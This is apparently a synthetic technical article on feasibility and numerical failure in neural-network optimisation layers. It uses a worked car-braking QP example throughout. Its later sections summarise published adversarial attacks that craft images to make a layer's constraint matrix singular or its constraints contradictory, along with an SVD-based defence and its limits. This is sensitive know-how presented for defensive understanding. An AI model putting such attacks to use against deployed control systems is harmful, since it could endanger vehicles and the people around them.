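# Feasibility guarantees and runtime fallbacks for optimisation layers in neural networks

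## What an optimisation layer computes, and what it means for it to have no solution

An optimisation layer is a neural network layer whose output is the solution to an optimisation problem. An ordinary layer applies an explicit formula: it multiplies its input by learned weights, adds a constant and applies a simple function such as tanh. In an optimisation layer, the input instead sets numbers in the problem's objective or constraints. A solver then searches for the point that minimises the objective while satisfying the constraints, and the layer passes that point to the next layer or to the machine the network controls. Engineers use these layers when an output must stay within limits that an ordinary network would learn only approximately, as in robot control or speed planning for a self-driving car.

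Unlike an explicit formula, which gives an output for every input, an optimisation problem may have no solution, because its constraints can contradict each other. Even when a solution exists, numerical errors can stop the solver from finding it, or the solver can take too long. Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elastic ODYN* that most solvers and differentiable layers still assume that a solution exists.

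### From the input to the output

The standard case is the quadratic program (QP), which minimises a quadratic function subject to linear equalities and inequalities:

minimise ½xᵀQx + qᵀx  subject to  Ax = b  and  Gx ≤ h

The vector x holds the quantities the layer chooses. Q and q define the objective to be minimised. Each row of A and the matching entry of b define an equality constraint, and each row of G and the matching entry of h define an inequality constraint. These six arrays are the problem data. The points that satisfy every constraint form the feasible set, and the problem is infeasible when that set is empty. Q must be positive semidefinite, meaning xᵀQx is never negative. This makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also global. If xᵀQx is positive for every non-zero x and the feasible set is not empty, there is exactly one solution.

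*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) turned the QP into a general-purpose layer. Earlier work had differentiated through the solutions of special problems or problems with only equality constraints. OptNet handles equality and inequality constraints together, and any of the six arrays may depend on the previous layer's output. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (Katyal, 2024) traces the later extension from QPs to a much wider class of convex problems.

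In a forward pass, which computes an output from an input, the earlier layers turn the input, say a camera image, into a vector θ. The program places the entries of θ in their positions in Q, q, A, b, G and h and fills the remaining positions with constants. The solver then returns the minimiser x*, which is the layer's output.

Amos and Kolter also wrote a solver, qpth, that handles a batch of problems at once on a graphics processor. It took 0.18 seconds on average for 128 random problems with 100 variables and 100 inequalities each, compared with 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi. They built every test problem around a point chosen beforehand, which guaranteed a solution, so the timings don't include any infeasible problems.

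An unusual input can corrupt only the problem data that depend on it. OptNet's layer for 4×4 Sudoku learns its constraints during training and then uses the same ones for every puzzle, so the input affects only q. Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) note in *Beyond NaN* that their attack, which corrupts the matrix A, does not work on such a layer. They instead attacked a Jigsaw Sudoku network, which infers the shapes of the regions, and hence A and b, from an image. In their third test case, a speed planner for a car, the network infers the equality constraints from a picture of a traffic sign, while G and h, which encode the car's physical limits, are constant.

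### A braking example

A much smaller speed planner is enough to show both a solution and the lack of one. A car travels at v metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and a network estimates the distance d to the obstacle. The layer chooses the acceleration a, in metres per second squared, which is negative when the car brakes. Braking at a constant rate r stops the car after v²/(2r) metres, so stopping within d requires r to be at least v²/(2d). The layer looks for the gentlest acceleration that obeys this stopping rule and the limits of the brakes and engine:

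minimise a²  subject to  −8 ≤ a ≤ 3  and  a ≤ −v²/(2d)

In the standard form, x is the single number a, Q is 2, q is 0, there are no equalities, and the inequalities are −a ≤ 8, a ≤ 3 and a ≤ −v²/(2d). The distance estimate d affects only the right-hand side of the last inequality, the stopping rule.

At v = 20 m/s and d = 40 m, the rule requires a ≤ −5. The feasible set runs from −8 to −5, and the answer is −5. If the estimate d is 20 m instead, the rule requires a ≤ −10, but the brakes reach only −8, so no value of a satisfies both limits. At this speed, the smallest estimate with a solution is 25 m, where the feasible set is the single point −8.

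A better solver would not help at 20 m, because no solution exists. This is true whether the obstacle really is 20 m away or the network has mistaken 40 m for 20 m. The car can still brake fully at −8, but that is not a solution to the problem as the designer posed it. The designer can make it one by adding slack variables, which allow a constraint to be violated in exchange for a penalty in the objective.

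### The conditions for an optimum

The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions use a number called a multiplier for each constraint. The vector λ contains the multipliers for the inequalities, and ν contains those for the equalities. A point x solves a convex QP exactly when some λ and ν, together with x, satisfy the four KKT conditions.

1. Primal feasibility: Ax = b and Gx ≤ h. The point obeys every constraint.
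2. Dual feasibility: λ ≥ 0. An inequality can push the solution in one direction only.
3. Complementary slackness: λᵢ(Gx − h)ᵢ = 0 for every i. An inequality with room to spare has multiplier zero.
4. Stationarity: Qx + q + Aᵀν + Gᵀλ = 0. The pull of the cost and the push of the constraints cancel out.

For convex problems in general, this equivalence needs a further assumption, usually Slater's condition that some point satisfies the inequalities strictly. *Convex Optimization* notes that linear inequalities need not hold strictly, so a QP needs only a feasible point.

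In the braking example at 40 m, the stopping rule holds with equality at a = −5. The two actuator limits are not reached, so their multipliers are zero. Stationarity then requires 2 × (−5) + λ = 0, so the stopping rule's multiplier λ is 10. A multiplier is the rate at which the optimal cost falls as its constraint is loosened. Loosening the rule to a ≤ −4.9 lowers the cost from 25 to 24.01, a drop of 0.99, close to the predicted 10 × 0.1 = 1. At an estimate of 20 m, no value of a satisfies the first condition, whatever the multipliers are.

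### How gradients pass through the layer

Training adjusts the network's weights by following the gradient of a loss, so it needs to know how x* moves when the problem data move. There is no formula for x* to differentiate. Amos and Kolter differentiate the KKT conditions instead, taking the three that are equations: stationarity, the equality constraints and complementary slackness. If only q, b and h change, small changes satisfy

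Q dx + Gᵀdλ + Aᵀdν = −dq

D(λ)(G dx − dh) + D(Gx − h) dλ = 0

A dx = db

where D(·) is the diagonal matrix with the given vector on its diagonal. This is a linear system in dx, dλ and dν. The solver has already factorised an equivalent matrix on its way to the solution, so the backward pass costs almost nothing extra. Magoon, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers*, drop the inequalities that have room to spare, which leaves a smaller system and lets them use any QP solver for the forward pass. They too assume that the problem is feasible.

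For the car at 40 m, only the stopping rule is active, so the second equation reduces to da = dh. The rule's right-hand side is −v²/(2d), and its derivative with respect to d is v²/(2d²), or 0.125. Increasing the distance estimate by one metre therefore makes the braking gentler by about 0.125 m/s², and backpropagation multiplies the incoming gradient by 0.125.

Amos and Kolter prove that the output has a well-defined derivative at almost every setting of the data, provided that Q is positive definite and the rows of A are linearly independent. Neither condition concerns the inequalities, so the result also needs an unstated third condition, that the problem is feasible. The braking problem at 20 m, for example, has Q = 2 and no equalities, so it meets both stated conditions, but it has no solution to differentiate. Bambade, Schramm and colleagues (2024) explain in *Leveraging Augmented-Lagrangian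 Techniques for Differentiating over Infeasible Quadratic Programs in Machine Learning* that *OptNet* ensures feasibility by learning a feasible point along with the constraints, which means the designer can no longer choose h freely. The standard layer is unsuitable when a network sets the constraints without such a construction. *A Hybrid Learning-to-Optimize Framework for Mixed-Integer Quadratic Programming* (2025) rules it out because the integer values that its network predicts can make the QP infeasible during training.

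The linear system also leaves out the conditions Gx ≤ h and λ ≥ 0. It gives a finite gradient at any point where its matrix is invertible, even if that point is the last iterate of a solver that failed. A finite gradient is therefore not evidence that the forward pass found a solution.

### Proving that no solution exists

One feasible point is enough to prove that a problem is feasible. Farkas' lemma supplies an equally compact proof of the opposite. Write all the constraints as inequalities Ax ≤ b, turning each equality into two opposite inequalities, so that A and b now stand for the complete list. The lemma states:

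Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when some y ≥ 0 has Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy < 0.

The vector y is called an infeasibility certificate because it proves that no x satisfies all the inequalities. Any x that did would also satisfy their sum weighted by y, since the weights are not negative. But the left side of that sum is zero and the right side is negative, so the sum cannot hold. It is harder to prove the converse, that such a y exists whenever the inequalities have no common solution.

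When the estimate is 20 m, the brake limit −a ≤ 8 conflicts with the stopping rule a ≤ −10. The certificate y = (1, 1) gives each constraint a weight of one, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −2, which is impossible. The engine limit a ≤ 3 would have weight zero in the full list, so a designer can also use the non-zero weights to see which constraints to look at. Anyone can check the certificate by hand without trusting the solver that produced it.

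The certificate is closely related to the multipliers. Giving both constraints the same multiplier t and adding their violations, each multiplied by t, to the objective a² gives a² + t(−a − 8) + t(a + 10) = a² + 2t. For a feasible a, the added terms could not be positive, so a² would have to be at least 2t. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no finite objective value is possible. Some solvers produce a certificate as they run. OSQP's *The solver* gives the conditions used by that open-source program, which hold only up to a tolerance. Papatheodorou and colleagues consider certificates numerically fragile and think they take a lot of computation to obtain afterwards.

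### Five outcomes of a solver call

A call to the solver can end in five ways, one of which is infeasibility. OSQP's *Status values and errors* and *The OPTQP Procedure*, which covers a commercial solver from SAS, list separate codes for most of the five.

| Outcome | What is true of the problem | OSQP status | SAS status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | A point meets the KKT conditions within tolerance | solved | OPTIMAL |
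| Infeasible | No point satisfies all the constraints | primal infeasible | INFEASIBLE |
| Unbounded | The cost falls without limit inside the feasible set | dual infeasible | UNBOUNDED |
| Numerical failure | Unknown; the arithmetic broke down | no general status; some setup errors | FAILED |
| Out of time or iterations | Unknown; the solver stopped early | maximum iterations reached; run time limit reached | ITERATION_LIMIT_REACHED; TIME_LIMIT_REACHED |

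OSQP returns the status "solved" once the errors in the constraints and in stationarity fall below thresholds that the user can set. Its status "solved inaccurate" allows errors ten times as large. A solver can also meet these thresholds on a problem that is itself wrong. If the network outputs a distance of −10 m, the braking constraint becomes a ≤ 20, and the correct solution to that problem is a = 0, which means no braking.

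An unbounded problem has a direction along which the objective decreases forever without violating a constraint. The braking layer has no such direction, because a must lie between −8 and 3. According to Papatheodorou and colleagues, these directions are rare in robotics and usually indicate missing bounds or a learned Q that has stopped being positive semidefinite during training. Wong and colleagues confirm that a plain gradient update can make Q lose this property. Once Q has a negative eigenvalue, the problem may no longer be convex, and OSQP can fail to detect this if the eigenvalue is only slightly negative.

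Numerical failure can occur even when a problem has a solution. The equations x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + 1.0000001x₂ = 1 have the solution (1, 0). Changing the right-hand side of the second equation to 1.0000001 moves the solution to (0, 1), so rounding errors of that size can change the answer completely. Systems like this are called nearly singular. Wong and colleagues crafted inputs that made the constraint matrix singular and the output NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result. In the braking layer, a stationary car with a distance estimate of zero produces NaN before the solver starts, because the layer computes 0/0.

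When a solver stops at its time or iteration limit, that doesn't establish whether a solution exists. The last iterate may be close to the optimum or may violate the constraints, so the calling code has to check it.

The reported status can be wrong in both directions. MOSEK's *Addressing numerical issues* describes a problem with the bounds −10⁻⁹ ≤ x₁ ≤ 10⁻⁹ and x₄ ≥ 10⁻⁴, where a chain of equalities makes x₁ equal to 10⁻⁶x₄. The problem is feasible, since x₄ = 10⁻⁴ satisfies every constraint. But MOSEK, a commercial solver, simplifies the problem first, rounds the tightly bounded x₁ to zero, and reports that the problem is infeasible. The opposite error is more dangerous for a vehicle. While testing their speed planner, Wong and colleagues found that qpth, given contradictory inequalities, returned an ordinary-looking number with no warning. CVXPY, a general modelling tool, correctly reported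 the problem as infeasible. A safeguard that checks only for NaN or a missing output would have passed qpth's number on to the car.

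## Finding which inputs make the constraints contradict each other

At 20 m/s, the braking layer has no solution once the distance estimate falls below 25 m. A designer can find limits like this before the system runs by listing each piece of problem data, marking whether the input can change it, and working out which combinations of values leave no solution.

### The inventory

For the braking layer the list is short.

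| Problem data | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Q and q | 2 and 0 | Fixed by the designer |
| A and b | None | The layer has no equalities |
| G | −1, 1, 1 | Fixed by the designer |
| First two entries of h | 8 and 3 | Fixed: the limits of the brakes and the engine |
| Third entry of h | −v²/(2d) | v from the car's speed measurement, d from the network |

Whether the constraints can be satisfied depends only on A, b, G and h, not on the objective. If all four are fixed and the designer has found one point that satisfies the constraints, that point stays feasible for every input, whatever Q and q the network computes. OptNet's 4×4 Sudoku layer is like this after training. Such a layer can still be unbounded or fail numerically.

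Once the network computes any part of the constraints, a feasible point found in advance no longer guarantees feasibility, because the next input may exclude it. A computed constraint can also contradict a fixed one. In the speed planner of Wong and colleagues, a stop sign becomes an equality that sets the target speed to zero, while fixed inequalities rule out negative speeds and accelerations above 14 m/s². A stop sign is compatible with both limits. If the network misread a sign and computed a target speed of −5, no plan could satisfy both the equality and the fixed limits.

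Some computed numbers appear in a constraint without affecting the feasible set. *DEPICT* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calibration factor that multiplies a whole constraint, which leaves the feasible set and the solution unchanged as long as the factor is positive. A negative factor reverses the inequality. Multiplying the stopping rule by 2d gives 2d·a ≤ −v², which is the same rule for every positive d. But if d is estimated as −100 m at 20 m/s, the original rule becomes a ≤ 2 and the layer does not brake, while the multiplied rule becomes a ≥ 2 and the layer accelerates towards the obstacle. The inventory should therefore record the range of each computed number as well as its position.

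### The problem data that have a solution

Farkas' lemma turns the inventory into a test. Write all the constraints as Ax ≤ b again, and suppose that only b depends on the input. A solution exists exactly when there is no infeasibility certificate, which gives the condition:

Ax ≤ b has a solution exactly when bᵀy ≥ 0 for every y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy = 0.

The vectors y in this condition depend only on A. There are infinitely many, but each is a sum of non-negative multiples of finitely many basic vectors, so the designer can work out the basic vectors once and test b against those alone. Each one gives a linear inequality that b must satisfy. The number of basic vectors can grow very quickly with the number of constraints, so a complete list is practical only for small layers.

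In the braking layer, A is the column (−1, 1, 1) and b is (8, 3, −v²/(2d)). The equation Aᵀy = 0 means that y₁ = y₂ + y₃, and every non-negative y of this form is a combination of (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The vector (1, 1, 0) pairs the brake limit with the engine limit and requires 8 + 3 ≥ 0, which is always true. The vector (1, 0, 1) pairs the brake limit with the stopping rule and requires

8 − v²/(2d) ≥ 0, which for positive d means d ≥ v²/16.

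This gives the 25 m limit at 20 m/s, and 56.25 m at 30 m/s. Even a steady and correct estimate of 40 m leaves no solution if the car travels faster than about 25.3 m/s. Negative estimates pass the test, so data can pass without being sensible.

Raising an entry of b only loosens a constraint. So if the equalities are fixed and the designer knows the lowest value that each varying entry of b can take, they can check the whole range by solving the problem once, with all of those entries at their lowest. If that problem has a solution, so does every other problem in the range.

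This shortcut fails when A depends on the input, because testing both ends of a range can miss a value in between where the constraints have no solution. For example, θx ≤ −1 has the solution x = 1 at θ = −1 and x = −1 at θ = 1, but at θ = 0 it becomes 0 ≤ −1, which no x satisfies. The vectors y also change with A, so the designer cannot list them in advance.

### Constraints that have a solution but are wrong

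A bad prediction can also produce constraints that have a solution, but one that violates the true constraints. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, the obstacle is 30 m away and the network estimates 40 m. The layer brakes at 5 m/s², which is correct for 40 m, but stopping within 30 m takes 6.67 m/s², so the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The solver reports success and produces no infeasibility certificate.

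Protecting against wrong solutions makes empty feasible sets more likely. Subtracting a margin of 10 m from every estimate would have stopped this car in time, but at 20 m/s the layer would then have no solution for any estimate below 35 m, including correct ones. The method in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) constructs a set of decisions that lies inside the true feasible set with high probability. An empty set also meets that requirement, so the difficulty is keeping the set large enough to be useful.

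The same conflict affects control barrier functions (CBFs). A CBF is a function of the system's state whose sign indicates whether the state is safe, and it yields a constraint on the control at each instant. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies a CBF to a system that has to estimate its own state. Allowing for more estimation error shrinks the set of states in which the QP is guaranteed to have a solution.

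### Training a predictor on the decisions it leads to

Ordinary training minimises the error in the predicted numbers, often the mean squared error (MSE). It penalises a distance estimate that is 10 m too long as much as one that is 10 m too short, although only the long one makes the car brake too late. Decision-focused learning trains the network on the quality of the resulting decision instead. Most of this research is about predicting numbers in the objective. *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2025) introduces Odece, a version for numbers in the constraints.

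Write constraint i as gᵢ(x; ρ) ≤ 0, where ρ stands for the unknown numbers. The network predicts ρ̂, and the solver returns x̂ for that prediction. The training data also contain the true ρ and its solution x*. Odece combines two losses, both using softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of max(0, z), and a small margin m:

- The infeasibility penalty loss is zero if x̂ satisfies the true constraints. Otherwise it adds softplus(m − gᵢ(x̂; ρ̂)) for each true constraint that x̂ violates. It falls as the predicted constraints come to exclude x̂ too.
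- The optimality-preserving loss adds softplus(m + gᵢ(x*; ρ̂)) for every constraint. It falls as x* moves further inside the predicted constraints.

Training minimises α times the infeasibility penalty plus 1 − α times the optimality-preserving loss. With a true distance of 30 m and an estimate of 40 m, the infeasibility penalty pushes the estimate down, since any estimate below 40 m excludes a = −5. The optimality-preserving loss penalises estimates below 30 m, which would exclude the correct answer. It also discourages empty feasible sets, because a set that contains x* cannot be empty. Neither loss gives any guarantee for new inputs.

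Mandi and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. Two were knapsack problems, where the goal is to choose the most valuable selection from 50 items within three capacity limits. The network predicted the item weights in one and the capacities in the other. In the third task, a factory bought ore of uncertain metal content from ten suppliers to make brass. The table shows the share of test decisions that violated the true constraints, and the regret, which is how far the objective fell short of the best possible value. All figures are averages over five runs.

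| Task | Violations, MSE | Violations, Odece (α = 0.8) | Regret, MSE | Regret, Odece (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, unknown weights | 33.5% | 6.5% | 6.3% | 12.7% |
| Knapsack, unknown capacities | 58.8% | 3.8% | 17.1% | 42.8% |
| Brass production | 53.2% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 48.6% |

A lower α can give a better trade-off between violations and regret. With unknown weights, α = 0.5 gave 13.4% violations and a regret of 8.1%, but at α = 0.2 violations rose to 95.2%. Regret covers only the decisions that satisfied the true constraints, so low regret doesn't mean few violations. CombOptNet, an earlier method, had zero regret with unknown weights even though it violated the constraints in 99.6% of cases.

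These results concern wrong solutions and provide little evidence about empty feasible sets, because taking no items satisfies any non-negative capacity, and a factory can always buy more ore if the predicted metal contents are positive. Even the lowest violation rate in the table would be far too high for a brake.

### Early training, unfamiliar inputs and adversaries

Early in training, the network's predictions are poor, and so are the constraints it computes. Papatheodorou and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated a four-legged robot's mass, centre of mass, friction and force limit from 36 poses. With their initial guesses, no permitted contact forces could exactly balance the robot in any pose. *On the Differentiability of the Primal-Dual Interior-Point Method* (2024) also warns that contradictions arise easily when a layer learns its constraint matrices.

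Failures at this stage mostly waste computing time, but a contradiction can go unnoticed throughout training. The controller in *MPC-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Verifiable Model-Free Control* (2023) runs a fixed number of solver iterations on a learned QP. These iterations return a vector even if the QP has no solution, and the resulting control may still work well in practice, so a good reward is not evidence that the learned constraints are consistent.

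In operation, the network may receive an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those it was trained on. The resulting error is not chosen to cause a contradiction, so whether it does depends on its size and direction. Suppose the distance estimates are normally distributed around a true distance of 40 m, with a standard deviation of 5 m. About 0.13% of them would fall below 25 m. If fog tripled the standard deviation to 15 m, about 16% would.

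A low probability of bad inputs offers little protection against an adversary, who needs to find and present only one. For the braking layer, the adversary needs an image that lowers d below 25 m. An adversary who knows the network's weights can search for one by following the gradient of d with respect to the pixels. With many computed constraints, it is less obvious which ones to make contradict each other.

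Wong and colleagues describe a search for such contradictions in an appendix, separate from their attack through nearly singular matrices. They let the input determine A and keep b fixed, and note that the attack is easier if b varies too. A certificate y can be scaled so that bᵀy = −1. The constraints are therefore contradictory exactly when some y satisfies the equations Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy = −1 and also has no negative entries. The search repeats four steps:

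1. Compute A from the current input.
2. Measure how far the equations for y are from having any solution.
3. Solve a small QP for the squared distance between the solutions of those equations and the vectors with no negative entries.
4. Add the two measurements, with most of the weight on the one from step 2, and change the input in the direction that lowers the sum.

If both measurements reach zero, a certificate exists and the layer has no solution. The QP in step 3 also had a singular matrix, so a small term was added to its diagonal. The entries of y were then required to be slightly above zero to allow for the error this introduced.

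Wong and colleagues demonstrated the search only on synthetic data with a 2 by 2 matrix, meaning two inequalities in two variables. This case is unusual because each inequality allows half of the plane, and two half-planes always overlap unless their boundary lines are parallel. The search therefore had to align the two lines to within the precision of the arithmetic. With more inequalities than variables, contradictions can fill whole ranges of values, as they do in the braking layer for every d between 0 and 25 m. That should make them easier to hit, but there is no success rate to confirm it. For larger matrices, the team could not use qpth, which mishandles contradictory inequalities. The alternative solver was much slower and sometimes failed before any attack began, and the team left these cases to future work.

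### How often natural shifts empty the feasible set

Few published studies measure how often an ordinary change in the inputs leaves a layer without a solution. One reason, according to *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026), is that most evaluations of decision-focused learning use the same feasible region in training and testing. The paper's own experiments change the constraints, for example by tightening a knapsack's capacity from 0.5 to 0.3, but the tighter knapsack still has a solution, and the experiments measure regret.

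Robotics studies tend to count collisions. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) trained a network to estimate the distance and direction of an obstacle from a car's laser scans. A QP then changed the car's planned motion as little as the safety constraint allowed. In simulation, the car never hit the small round obstacles it was trained on. With larger squares, triangles and stars, it collided in 18% of 1,000 runs and got stuck in another 18.4%. The collision rate of a four-legged robot with a camera rose from 2% to 97% when the scene became foggy and a cube replaced the spherical obstacle. These counts do not distinguish cases where the constraints had no solution from cases where they were solvable but wrong.

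*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) comes closer, reporting that about 10% of simulated runs with 20 obstacles ended in a collision even though a QP filtered the controls. It lists constraints that become incompatible under limited actuation, numerical tolerances, and the gap between control updates as possible causes, but doesn't measure the share of each. *When Environments Shift* (2026) tests model predictive control (MPC), which solves an optimisation over a short future horizon at each step and applies only the first action. It reports how often the vehicle stayed safe and how often the predictions held across ten increasingly shifted environments. Its safety theorem assumes that the optimisation problem has a solution at every step.

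Violation rates are no substitute for the missing infeasibility rate, because a network can violate constraints that are possible to satisfy. *LMI-Net* (2026) reports that a network trained only with a penalty for violations broke the constraints in 94.4% of cases on one shifted test set and 77.7% on another. The paper's own method, which enforces the constraints, satisfied them in every case on the first set, so all of those problems had solutions. To find the infeasibility rate of a particular layer, a designer has to compare the network's predictions on shifted inputs with that layer's own version of the limit d ≥ v²/16.

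## Preventing numerical failure when the constraint matrix is nearly singular

When the matrix A in the equality constraints Ax = b is nearly singular, a solution usually exists, but rounding errors prevent the solver from calculating it reliably. Loosening the inequalities can restore a solution when they contradict each other, but it does not fix this problem. The remedy has to change A or how the solver handles it.

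The singular values of a matrix A measure how much it stretches vectors in different directions. Solving Ax = b reverses this stretching, which means dividing by the singular values. If the smallest one is tiny, a small rounding error in b can become a large error in x. If it is zero, the solver may divide by zero and return NaN. The condition number κ, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is an upper bound on how much solving the equations can magnify a relative error in b.

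The equations x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + 1.0000001x₂ = 1 have a condition number of about 40 million. According to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2021), computers store about 7 decimal digits in single precision and 16 in double precision. Solving these equations can therefore leave no correct digits in single precision and about eight in double precision. The qpth solver can lose more digits because it factorises AQ⁻¹Aᵀ, according to a NumPy translation of its code by the GitHub user msakai. If Q is the identity matrix, this squares the condition number and leaves about one correct digit in double precision.

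When the constraint matrix A is exactly singular, the constraints may be redundant rather than contradictory. For example, writing x₁ + x₂ = 1 twice gives a singular A, and the second equation is redundant. If the second equation is instead x₁ + x₂ = 2, there is no solution. A solver that divides by the zero singular value can fail in both cases.

### Searching for an input that makes the matrix singular

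Wong and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to attack an optimisation layer in this way. Their attacker knows the network's weights and wants an input that makes the layer return NaN. The input can be any image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacker can also keep it close to a real image if a person might see it.

They tried three searches, each of which changes the input step by step using gradients:

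- **Zeroing a row or column.** The search copies the current A, sets its first row or column to zero and uses the result as a target. It then changes the input until the network produces that target.
- **Zeroing a singular value.** The target is the singular matrix closest to A, which the search builds by setting the smallest singular value to zero.
- **Raising the condition number.** The search has no target and follows the gradient of log κ upwards.

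The first test used random inputs and a layer that assigned them to bins, with either 40 or 50 equalities in 50 variables. The other two used the Jigsaw Sudoku network and the speed planner. In the speed planner test, the attacker could change only the picture of the traffic sign, not the car's measured state or physical limits. The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced NaN.

| Test | Zeroing a row or column | Zeroing a singular value | Raising the condition number |
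|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 40 × 50 | 100% | 0.67% | 85.33% |
| Synthetic, 50 × 50 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 100% | 6.67% | 53.33% |
| Speed planning | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The second search should be the easiest in theory because its target is the closest, but rebuilding the matrix from its singular values introduces rounding errors, so the target is no longer exactly singular. The third search often stalled at a condition number that was high but not high enough to produce NaN. The table counts only NaN, so a search that produced a finite but badly wrong answer is recorded as a failed search, which makes the low percentages weak evidence of safety.

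Less specific attacks did not work. Wong and colleagues tried to cause an overflow by making the Sudoku network's output as large as possible, but the condition number levelled off at around 1,000 and none of 30 images produced NaN.

### Raising the small singular values

Wong and colleagues doubted that any fixed default action would be safe in every situation, so their defence tries to prevent the NaN itself. It sits between the network and the solver and keeps the condition number of A at or below a bound B, which the designer chooses:

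1. Compute the singular value decomposition (SVD), A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values σᵢ.
2. If the condition number is at most B, pass A to the solver unchanged.
3. Otherwise, replace each σᵢ with max(σᵢ, σₘₐₓ/B), where σₘₐₓ is the largest singular value.
4. Rebuild the matrix as A′ = UΣ′Vᵀ and pass A′ to the solver.

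Step 3 of the paper's printed algorithm uses "min", but the text describes raising the small singular values, which requires "max". The printed version gives no protection, because it leaves a singular value of zero at zero.

With the defence in place, none of the three attacks produced NaN in any test, at B = 2, 10, 100 or 200. Limiting only the largest singular value, a known defence against ordinary adversarial examples, did not work. The smallest singular value could still reach zero, so zeroing a row or column still broke every model.

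The defence also changes what the network learns. The next table shows the average test loss for networks trained with and without it. Lower is better, and losses are comparable only within a column.

| Bound | Synthetic, 40 × 50 | Synthetic, 50 × 50 | Jigsaw Sudoku (× 10⁻⁴) | Speed planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 24.99 | 4.43 | 1.09 | 7,928.76 |
| B = 2 | 9.14 | 6.41 | 0.93 | 6.64 |
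| B = 10 | 11.67 | 11.53 | 0.82 | 83.3 |
| B = 100 | 23.36 | 6.36 | 0.96 | 117.8 |
| B = 200 | 23.27 | 3.93 | 0.99 | 1,381.9 |

The loss fell in most cases, but with a 50 × 50 matrix it rose at three of the four bounds, and at B = 10 it more than doubled. Wong and colleagues suggest that a low bound gives steadier gradients but can also exclude the matrix the network should learn. No bound was best everywhere, so a designer has to tune B for each task.

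The speed-planning figures make the improvement look larger than it is. Without the defence, the standard deviation across runs was 38,565, so a few very bad runs probably account for most of the average. In an earlier version of the planner with a different activation function, the undefended network had the lower average loss, but only 12.8% of its training runs succeeded and the average excluded the failed runs. The defence's main benefit in this task may be that it lets training finish.

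The defence cannot bound the condition number of a matrix made up entirely of zeros. Suppose the designer of the braking layer had written the stopping rule as the equality 2d·a = −v². The matrix A is then the single number 2d, so its condition number is 1 for every d except zero, and the defence is never triggered. At 20 m/s, a distance estimate of one millimetre would require an acceleration of −200,000 m/s². At d = 0 the equation becomes 0·a = −400, and raising the singular value to σₘₐₓ/B has no effect because σₘₐₓ is also zero. Wong and colleagues tried and failed to force an all-zero matrix in the Sudoku network, but when there is only one equality, zeroing a single row produces one.

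### A finite answer can still break the original equations

The solver now receives A′ instead of A, so its answer satisfies different equations. Take A = diag(1, 10⁻⁹), b = (1, 1) and B = 100. The original equations, x₁ = 1 and 10⁻⁹x₂ = 1, have the solution (1, 10⁹). The defence raises the second singular value to 0.01, and the solver returns (1, 100). The result looks ordinary, but substituting it into the original second equation gives 10⁻⁷ instead of 1.

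Wong and colleagues prove that if x* solves the original equations and x′ the altered ones, the distance between them is at most κ/B times the length of x′. In the example, κ/B is 10 million and the actual distance is about 9.9995 million times the length of x′. The bound is accurate, but an error that large means the answer may be useless. Wong and colleagues suggest passing κ/B to the rest of the system, which can then use or reject the answer. The defence acts only when κ is greater than B, so the bound exceeds the length of x′ whenever the defence acts. A direct calculation from the singular values gives the slightly tighter limit κ/B − 1, which is close to zero when κ is only just above B.

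A low bound can also introduce errors into a problem that the solver would have handled easily. With A = diag(1, 0.005), κ is only 200 and the solution is (1, 200). At B = 100, the defence changes the answer to (1, 100), which brings the left side of the second equation to only half its required value. If an inequality also required x₂ ≥ 150, the defence would make a feasible problem infeasible.

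When the matrix is exactly singular, the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice inside the SVD routine. If the equation x₁ + x₂ = 1 appears twice, the defence correctly gives (0.5, 0.5). For the contradictory pair x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₂ = 2, at B = 100, it gives either (−24.25, 25.75) or (25.75, −24.25), because the SVD does not fix the sign of a singular vector whose singular value is zero. In both answers x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, so neither original equation is satisfied.

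How much the difference between A′ and A matters depends on what A represents. If the network learns its constraints from data with the defence in place, it learns to produce a useful A′, and the difference may be unimportant. If A encodes a physical law, the difference is an error in the physics, so the program should multiply the original A by the solution and compare the result with b. This check takes very little time.

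These examples favour a bound as high as the arithmetic allows. In a separate comparison of SVD routines, Wong and colleagues trained the 50 × 50 network at B = 10⁷ and got test losses of 4.01 and 4.21, slightly below the undefended 4.43. They report no attacks at that bound.

### Rescaling the equations and adding to the diagonal

Some matrices are nearly singular only because their equations use very different units. Multiplying the second equation of the example by 10⁹ turns A into the identity matrix and b into (1, 10⁹), and the solver then finds the exact solution. *Pinet* (2025) describes a layer that projects a network's output onto its constraints. The layer scales the rows and columns of A to reduce the condition number, solves the rescaled equations and converts the answer back. Unlike the SVD defence, rescaling preserves the original equations, so it makes sense to try it first.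 But it cannot fix near-singularity caused by two almost identical equations, such as the pair with a condition number of 40 million, and it cannot make a singular matrix nonsingular.

Another option is to discard the small singular values instead of raising them. PyTorch's pseudoinverse function, *torch.linalg.pinv*, does this for values below a threshold. With a threshold above 10⁻⁹, the example gives (1, 0). The second equation is still unsatisfied, but the answer contains no large number caused by the choice of B.

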